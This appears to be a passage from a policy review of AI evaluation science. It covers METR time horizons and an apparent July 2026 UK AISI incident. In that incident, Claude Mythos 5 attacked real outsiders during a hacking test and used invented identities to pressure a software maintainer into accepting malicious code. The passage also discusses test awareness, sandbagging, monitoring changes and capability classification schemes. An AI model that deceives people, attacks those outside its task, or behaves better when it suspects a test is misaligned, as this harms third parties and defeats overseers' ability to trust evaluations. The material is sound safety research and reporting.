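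*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, gives evidence on the other side. It notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. All these results can be true together, because current models seem to go far beyond their measured horizon when a job is precisely specified and easy to check, and to fall well short of it when someone has to work out what the job is.

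### Why a long horizon is not a measure of danger

Whether that pattern is reassuring depends on the threat. Breaking into a computer is a well-specified job with quick feedback, so an attacker may get more from a model than its horizon suggests. Growing a virus is not that kind of job, and METR's tasks include no laboratory work. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks.

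Even within computing, a horizon can't predict whether a model will complete a particular dangerous task. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 42% chance of success on a 20-hour task, but the model failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated network attack of about that length. These failures are consistent with METR's curve, which averages over many tasks, including some that a model fails every time. A regulator worried about network attacks would have learned more from the ten attempts than from the horizon.

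The choice of 50% is also a problem, because different threats call for different success rates. An attacker who can easily retry may need only one success in ten. With the values used for Opus 4.6 above, the formula puts the 10% horizon at about 470 hours, but that number is meaningless when the longest task takes 30 hours. If a single mistake would be disastrous, a 99% horizon would be more relevant, but METR does not publish one. METR estimates that measuring it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. The arithmetic is much the same as for ruling out a 1% success rate, except that the rare event is a failure. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be below 1%. If 2% were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions or the grader, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

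METR designed the horizon partly to track another danger, that AI systems could speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to control it. The tasks are closer to this threat, but a horizon still does not convert directly into a speed-up. Doubling the horizon may halve the number of times a person has to step in, but each intervention could then take longer because the failures are more complicated. To estimate the speed-up, METR would need records of how long people spend instructing the model, waiting for it and checking its work. Earlier in November, METR had published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That estimate is a more direct warning than any horizon, but it depends on internal evidence that outsiders can't examine.

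### What longer and messier tasks would cost

METR has described building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive", and the cost rises with task length. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so 100 tasks of one working week each would take 16,000 hours of expert time. At $150 an hour, the lower rate that reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 used for specialists' time, that would cost $2.4 million. With 100 tasks, the standard error on the success rate would be about 5 percentage points. A 99% horizon requires 300 tasks, which would raise the cost to $7.2 million for that one band of task lengths, and 300 month-long tasks would cost about $30 million. These figures exclude the cost of designing the tasks, repairing faulty ones and replacing people who give up.

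Untidy tasks need people to grade the results, and the grading has to be repeated for each new model. If a grader needed two hours per attempt, six attempts at each of 100 tasks would take 1,200 hours. The tasks would also have to include things that METR's tasks mostly leave out, such as colleagues, changing instructions and knowledge of earlier decisions. METR has no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean finishing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or with none.

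These sums are small compared with what developers spend on training, and a group of developers or governments could pay them. Time is a tighter constraint than money, because the horizon grows tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months. A set of tasks that takes a year to build would have to begin with tasks ten times as long as the best models can manage today, or it would be close to saturation when it was finished. If METR's staff were right about the evaluations they designed, models can't yet take over much of the work.

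A less labour-intensive approach is to keep the task fixed and measure how much faster people finish it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this by randomly assigning participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and giving them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody has to spend a month on a task to establish its length, and the test keeps working for as long as participants can still improve the script. But the pilot covered one well-defined task and compared two models with each other, so it does not show how much either helps compared with having no AI. Adding a group without AI would measure that, and adding a second task that people have to grade would show whether the speed-up carries over to work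 that requires judgement.

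## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test: measuring what a model will do

Hacking tests and time horizons measure what a model can do. AISI considers testing what a model will do a much harder scientific problem, because testers have to find out whether it misbehaves when it gets the chance. AISI collected such evidence by accident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 began to act against real people who were not involved in a test of its hacking ability.

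### How a capability test became evidence about propensity

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. AISI left internet access on, because a real attacker would have it, and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. Both choices were common in tests that measure the most a model can do.

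In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside its task. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

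Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affected, or 21%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 of 35 runs was affected. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Capability testers remove obstacles to see how far a model can get, but measuring propensity requires conditions like those in which people will use the model. AISI had also disabled safeguards that Anthropic's ordinary products have.

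XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of the task's instructions mistakenly ruled out the network that the intended solution required. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with this mistake, the model tried to attack the forbidden route. An impossible task may make a model more likely to break the rules, but AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The incident proves that the behaviour can happen, but 21% is only a rough estimate of how often it happened under those conditions.

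It was also unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. It often described them as part of the simulation, but Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that it concluded, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and then carried on.

### Replaying the incident

To find out what would have stopped Mythos 5, AISI and Anthropic each took records of the most serious run, changed something in them and let the model continue from there. Software simulated the internet in every replay, so the model could not reach real people. Both organisations published their results on 23 October.

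When an agent's record grows too long for the model to process at once, the model continues from a summary. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

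With all 16 factual clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, which implies with 95% confidence that the true rate in that situation is above 88%. When the team also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues found those three concerning, but the instruction still stopped far more attacks than the clarifications had. In the original test, AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as their developers intend.

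Anthropic replayed the run from different points, with and without edits to the record. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped in only 2% of cases, or 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" explains this.

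Momentum might also explain why AISI's clarifications had so little effect, since they came when the model was about to submit its code. But AISI's edits also mostly added facts, while Anthropic's most effective edit put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning. Testing both kinds of edit at both stages would show whether timing or content mattered more.

### What the models said when asked

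AISI also asked the models about the situation directly instead of letting them continue. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm real people and was outside the task, but it still attacked in replays with the same clarifications. Of the other six models in this comparison, five also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

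The size of this gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between what a model said and what it did in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking a model what it would consider harmful is easy, but these results suggest that its answers are a poor substitute for observing how it acts.

When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. The most common, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also use. In 12% of answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that June. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that AISI listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. AISI therefore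 suspects "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours conclusions that let it carry on with its task.

Anthropic had found something similar in September, when it assessed other incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking tests. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Anthropic also withdrew a claim from its first account in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

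### Newer models attacked less

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether other models would attack people outside the task. It ran each exercise two to five times per model and recorded the reasons models gave for holding back and whether they identified their tool results as fake.

| Model | Attempted the full attack | Main stated reason for not doing so | Said its tool results were fake |
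|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task | Under 10% |
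| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked in any run. GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might have attacked. Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. Its 300 runs without an attack put its attack rate in similar exercises below about 1%, or below 3% if repeats of the same exercise always turn out alike. Opus 4.8's 8% attack rate may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

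The results also varied greatly between tests. Mythos 5.1 attempted the full attack in one of 300 runs in this test, but when Anthropic recreated another of the incidents for its September assessment, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time. The models ranked similarly in both tests, and that ranking is probably more reliable than either set of percentages. A model's propensity to take harmful actions may depend too much on the situation to be expressed as a single number.

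Anthropic and AISI agree that the newer Claude models attacked less. Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped, and it has some direct evidence, because adding more of this training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. AISI could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better behaviour and how much from the models' growing suspicion that they were in a test.

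### Why fewer attacks do not show that a model is safer

A model's suspicions during a test can bias the result in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack more freely because nobody would get hurt, and testers may overestimate how often it would attack in reality. GPT-6 Astra mainly raised this problem. The newer Claude models mainly raised the opposite one, where a model may behave better than usual because it thinks the testers are checking its conduct, and they may underestimate how often it would attack.

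Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues report much higher rates for newer Claude models. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model never attacks when it suspects such a test. The measured attack rate is then

measured rate = (1 − s) × u

where s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test and u is its attack rate when it does not. For Mythos 5, s is about 2% and the measured rate is 60%, so u is about 61%. A new model with exactly the same u would score only 6% if it suspected a test in 90% of runs. Testers would see a tenfold improvement, and the model's behaviour in real use would not have changed at all.

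Awareness alone is less likely to explain a fall as large as Mythos 5.1's. For awareness to cut the attack rate from 61% to 0.3% by itself, the model would have had to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. If it suspected one in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be 3%, which is a large improvement on Mythos 5 but ten times the measured rate. So the newer models may well be safer, but AISI's test can't show by how much.

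Discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion would not solve this. A model may be most likely to voice suspicion when it is considering an attack, so the remaining runs would include fewer of the cases in which it was tempted. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned testing alignment. The question itself may have prompted that idea in some cases, so we can't tell from this figure how often the model had silently suspected a test.

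Stated awareness can also easily stop being a useful measure. If a developer trained a model on transcripts that never mention tests, the model might still recognize tests but stop saying so.

Models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its models' internal working traffic, where the work was real. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes its environment as simulated. That seems right as a rule for raising concern, because Mythos 5 described its environment that way while attacking a real person. The rule is harder to apply to GPT-6 Astra, whose descriptions were usually correct. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's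 earlier models, but some of that increase may come from its greater ability to detect simulations.

### Sandbagging, the same problem in capability tests

Evaluation awareness and sandbagging can both make a dangerous model look safe, the first by making its conduct look better than it is and the second by making its abilities look weaker. Both differ from ordinary under-elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out an ability that the model is not holding back.

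In July, Mythos 5 put, if anything, too much effort into solving a hacking exercise, so it was probably not underperforming on it. It might still underperform on a biology test.

Experiments with planted abilities give some idea of how well testers can detect sandbagging, and the results are discouraging. In Taylor and colleagues' 2025 audit, the team did worse than tossing a coin for each model would have done on average. These experiments also cannot show how often ordinary models sandbag, because the researchers planted the behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum judged that sandbagging without prompting was not yet a significant risk, but that judgement predates the models in AISI's test.

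Testers could look for sandbagging by giving a model the same tasks with different stated purposes, assigned at random. They might tell the model in one version that a high score would lead to wider release, and in another that it would lead to restrictions. If scores were lower in the second version, that would show that the model's effort depended on the stated consequences, even if testers didn't know how well it could do at its best. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the model might hold back equally in both versions or recognise the experiment.

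### Realistic tests can cause harm, and safe ones reveal less

In July, AISI gave its agents a real internet connection because a test without one can understate what an attacker could do. The connection also exposed strangers who had not agreed to take part. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

A fully simulated exercise avoids this danger, but the model may detect the simulation. This problem appears to grow with capability, which makes simulated tests least informative for the models that most need testing. Statements about simulation became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and AISI left Astra out of its main replay analysis because the model's output so often expressed suspicion of a simulation.

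AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, after three changes:

- Agents no longer get internet access by default, and AISI has tightened the controls on it.
- Monitoring runs during the test, so that staff can catch actions outside the task as they happen. In July, general security monitoring had raised the alarm only after the behaviour had begun.
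- AISI has reassessed how it designs tests. It had promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works.

The third change would help even if the first two failed, because fewer agents would face a task with no permitted solution. But it would also remove a situation that exposed misalignment more severe than Anthropic's own pre-release tests had shown. Anthropic acknowledged this, and also that it had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real, though it has since added one. Testers should keep impossible tasks, as long as they build them deliberately and run them without internet access.

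Better simulations would ease the conflict between realism and safety. Researchers could measure their quality by giving models records from simulated and real exercises and asking which is which. If a model does no better than chance, its behaviour in the simulation is more credible evidence of how it would behave in real use. Testers would have to repeat the check for each new model, and a model might get the answers wrong on purpose.

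Developers can also search records of real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. After the July incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no case as severe as the four it already knew about. This is useful reassurance that it had not missed other incidents as severe, but four in 481 million should not be read as a rate of misbehaviour, because few of those transcripts gave a model the means or a reason to attack anyone.

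### Cotra's case for publishing evidence before verifying claims

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety, and people were discussing how outsiders could verify such commitments. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this discussion takes up verification too early. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, is concerned with loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems undermine human control or seize it.

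She argues that there are no settled methods for finding out whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model or taught it to game the tests. Companies' safety claims are also too imprecise for an auditor to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She concludes that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence by testing many hypotheses about the risk and publishing as much of the underlying material as they can.

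Publication would let competing companies copy methods that work and bring in scientists who do not profit from faster development. It would also let readers judge the investigators as well as the companies. An auditor who publishes only a verdict could be careless or too friendly to the company without anyone noticing.

Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which she, Ryan Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk wrote up in a report published in August. They described their methods and enough of the evidence that, in her view, a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. METR withheld its prompts and code, and Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact some commercial secrets.

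The companies' revisions to their explanations support her. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic also changed its explanation between July and September, so an auditor who had verified either company's first account would have been checking the wrong claim.

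Her argument applies less well to commitments about actions. An inspector can check whether a company paused a training run or kept its monitors switched on without a settled science of models' goals. Publication also has a drawback that she does not dwell on: tests and transcripts can end up in the training data of later models and make those models better at recognising a test. Investigators could limit this by publishing results promptly and holding back some test material until they have stopped using it. AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review of the July incident.

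### What a model's internal states could add

Most of this evidence comes from what models did and wrote. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model, which might show that the model recognises a test even when it doesn't write that it does. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported what it called only weakly suggestive evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state, which is not enough to show that the model lied.

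Internal methods could be most useful for estimating u, the attack rate when a model does not suspect a test. Researchers would look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it and run the exercises again. If Mythos 5.1's attack rate rose from about 0.3% to 30%, test awareness would probably explain its earlier good behaviour, but not if the rate barely changed. Researchers would also need to suppress unrelated patterns by the same amount, to check whether any disturbance makes the model more reckless.

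A pattern that researchers take for recognition of a test may only track something superficial, such as the style of an exam question. They could check their method by training models to recognise an artificial sign of testing and seeing whether the method detects that recognition, as they do with planted abilities. In Taylor and colleagues' audit, the team could examine the models' internal activity but still misclassified most of the models. These methods also need access to a model's internal workings, which developers rarely give to outsiders. AISI had the models' full written reasoning but lacked detailed information about their training, and it could not establish why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did.

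## Sorting AI systems by what they can do: the EU code's list and ability scales

A government that wants developers to test for dangerous behaviour needs categories to tell them what to look for and to decide which systems deserve the strictest treatment. The EU mainly categorises systems by training compute. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the chairs who oversaw the drafting of the EU's code for AI developers warned that this measure may soon no longer identify the most advanced models. They had written the code's safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. Categories based on what models can do might work better, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues found "no widely accepted taxonomy for capabilities", so policymakers have to piece together evidence from separate benchmarks.

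### Thirteen capabilities and nine propensities

The EU's list is in the Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter names four main risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An appendix lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities of a model that could contribute to such risks. The law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the list is not exhaustive.

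The EU code's list sensibly includes propensities, because a list of capabilities alone would omit a system's tendency to use its abilities harmfully. Claude Mythos 5 showed both that tendency and an ability to deceive when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer in July 2026.

The list works as a reminder of what to test, but it can't sort models because it doesn't specify how much of each capability matters. A model that can explain a buffer overflow and a model that can take over a defended network both have some "offensive cyber capabilities". The entries also overlap. Autonomy is listed separately, but a model that plans far ahead and uses tools already has much of what most people mean by it.

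### How many public test questions cover the list

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many questions in public benchmarks address each item. It covered six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total: MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam, BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), CommonsenseQA and Big Bench Hard (a mix of hard reasoning tasks). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested.

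| Capability | Questions | Propensity | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | 31 | Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 | Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Autonomy | 5 | Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
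| Long-term planning, forecasting or strategy | 851 | Lawlessness | 1,353 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | Power-seeking or harmful resistance | 15 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 | | |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | | |
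| Using tools, including computers | 191 | | |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | | |

About one question in 4,000 (48 in total) concerns weapons or hacking. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the code requires, and their conclusion seems well supported.

The individual counts are less reliable. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini agreed with them well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But if the collection has only 48 weapons and hacking questions, the sample probably contained none, so it couldn't show whether Gemini recognises them. Some of the other labels look wrong. Of the 277 questions labelled as testing control of physical systems, 245 come from BBQ, the test of social bias. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last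 Exam, an academic exam, as testing harmful use of capabilities. It gave the same number a hallucination label, so it may have attached the same set of labels to most of the exam.

The categories also cause problems. A wrong answer on MMLU counts as a hallucination, although the model may simply not know the answer. Prandi and colleagues then treat hallucination as a component of harmful manipulation, which gives that risk 88% coverage. A model's score on a chemistry exam is very weak evidence of whether it could manipulate a voter. Carro and colleagues warn against this kind of mistake, in which evaluators confuse the quality they care about with the metric they have.

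### The tests that the count leaves out

One objection is that developers use specialised tests, rather than MMLU, to find out whether a model can help with a weapon. Many of these tests are private, and they include the planning trials and simulated network attacks that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have run. Prandi and colleagues list a biosecurity test, SecureBio, among the benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but it isn't one of the six they analysed. They also left out coding tests, the closest thing in their list to a test of AI research, so the zero for AI research is partly a result of what they chose to count.

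They reply that confidential tests are not part of any standard, public system of accountability. That is a good argument that outsiders can't compare companies, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that developers are "flying blind". The number of questions is also a poor measure of how well anyone has tested a danger. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, but it revealed more about hacking than MMLU's 115,700 questions could.

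The code requires more than benchmark scores. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what potential misusers could do. A multiple-choice exam that a model answers once, without tools, would not meet this requirement even if every question were about weapons.

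### Ordered levels

The simplest way to turn a list into a classification is to add levels. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) does this for autonomy. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with a person's confirmation, and at level 2, it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, and at level 4, it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment.

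Levels are easy to write into a rule, since a regulator can attach a duty to level 3 and everyone knows roughly what it means. But this works only if the levels form a real order, and an agent that starts other agents while a person approves every step has features of both level 4 and level 2. It is not obvious which should count. The levels also partly describe the software around a model. The same model could be at level 0 in a chat window and level 3 with a set of tools and a password, so a regulator would have to classify each set-up or assume the worst one. Toh and Jain have not tested whether different assessors would give a system the same level.

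### Profiles across separate abilities

A profile gives a model a separate level for each ability. The most developed example is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities:

- attention
- verbal comprehension and verbal expression
- forming abstractions
- identifying relevant information, critical thinking and knowing the limits of one's knowledge
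- modelling other minds
- logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning

Five more scales measure knowledge (natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and everyday life). The last two record how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person.

GPT-4o first rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to "5 or above", using written descriptions and examples of each level. Its ratings correlated well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average). The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they kept only the questions rated no higher on any other scale, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

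Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on that scale and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same. A regulator could therefore use ability to compare models tested on different sets of questions, which average scores don't allow.

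Researchers can predict whether an AI model will succeed at a new task by comparing its abilities with the task's demands. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task needs 4. Zhou and colleagues made their actual forecasts with a statistical model trained on the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the AI model gets right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

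| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the questions' words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings clearly carry over to unfamiliar questions better than the alternatives, but at 0.75 the predictor still ranks a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. It also did worse with stronger reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of very hard questions. The forecasts are weakest for strong models facing unfamiliar tasks, which are the cases a safety regulator cares about most.

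The shortage has become worse. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, looked at 21 models and found that the best had passed level 5 on every group of scales it examined. No question is rated above 5, so the best models' scores are extrapolations. As with METR's time horizon, the scale has no maximum but the question set does. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, which would need new questions. The questions are also text only and involve no tools or work as an agent, so this kind of profile doesn't yet cover hacking a network.

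### Equal averages, different danger

Profiles are still worth the effort because an average can hide the one ability that matters. For example, two hypothetical models might attempt a proxy task that requires finding the fault in a failed laboratory protocol.

| Ability | Level the task needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of social science | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Verbal expression | 2 | 5 | 3 |
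| Knowledge of natural science | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Any threshold on the average score treats the two models alike. The profile predicts that B will usually find the fault and A usually won't, so B should go to the biologists for closer testing. A would be the greater worry in a campaign of persuasive fake messages. An attacker who is already a biologist might not need B's knowledge. A profile therefore has to be read against a threat model, and if a regulator published profiles without one, readers would have to guess which scores mattered.

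Profiles can also show what a test actually measures. Zhou and colleagues check whether a benchmark includes a good range of difficulty in the ability it claims to test, and whether it mostly avoids demanding other abilities. Many benchmarks failed one or both checks. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demanded considerable ability on most of the other scales. If a biology proxy had the same fault, a model might fail it because of poor spatial reasoning and look safer than its knowledge of biology justifies.

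The method can make a similar mistake, as the Policy Lab's post points out. For example, a model with level 6 in formal science and level 1 in natural science might fail a question that needs level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, because its natural science is too weak. The method counts this as a failure in formal science, where the model is strong, and ignores it when measuring natural science. It is least accurate for models with very uneven abilities, even though a profile should be most useful for them.

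### FUSE: what a model knows, refuses and gives away

A profile can follow the steps of an attack instead of general abilities. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures three things, assuming a user with some scientific literacy but no expertise or laboratory. Knowledge is how well the model answers hazardous multiple-choice questions. Defence is how well it resists an AI agent that tries over several turns to persuade it to comply. Harm is how usable its answers are when it complies, reported together with how often it does not comply. The paper keeps these results separate because it is hard to use a single number to rank a model that gives detailed instructions once in fifty requests against one that gives vague instructions half the time.

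Defence depends on the model's training to refuse and on the company's filters, so it is not a capability. In one case, the filters silently blocked as much as 79% of requests. It is useful to keep knowledge separate from defence because, if the model's weights leak, the knowledge remains but the defence may not.

Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemistry and biology. Knowledge rose in every family of models, defence improved in only some, and answers from models that complied did not become less usable. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence. The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, which the researchers take as evidence that the measures are distinct. This evidence is weak because, with only 12 models, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero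 to 0.86.

The scoring needs more work before anyone uses it to set a limit. Three human experts agreed closely with one another, but the AI judge scored defence 24 points higher than they did on a 100-point scale, which makes models look safer, and harm 18 points higher, which makes them look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models, though its ranking on harm matched the experts' only moderately (0.63). They have tried the framework on hacking with three models, and it excludes long-running autonomous agents.

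### Tiers that combine capability with access

Toh and Jain use their autonomy levels as part of a larger scheme that decides who may use a system. Tier 1 systems are for learning and anyone can download them. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations can use, with full records and no public weights. An assessor gives a system a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The final tier is the highest of the four:

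T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_consequence, T_use and safety)

Taking the maximum avoids the problem with averages. A small model that designs genetic sequences might be tier 1 on general capability but tier 3 on consequences, and it would go into tier 3. Taking the maximum also causes more false alarms. If each of the four axes had a 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless system in tier 3, and the errors were independent, the system would have a 19% chance of ending up there.

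Access belongs in the scheme because the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on who has it and in what form. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter open model for under $200, so a test of the original is weak evidence of how modified copies will behave. Anthropic already uses a similar scheme on a small scale with Fable and Mythos. Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and that some developers will publish their models' weights anyway.

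Nobody has tested this scheme. Toh and Jain don't classify any real systems or set a numerical boundary between tiers 2 and 3. They want that decision to depend mainly on dangerous-capability evaluations, so every weakness in those tests would also affect the tiers. A developer could also declare a harmless purpose, although under their rules this can't lower a tier set by the other axes.

### Do human categories fit machines?

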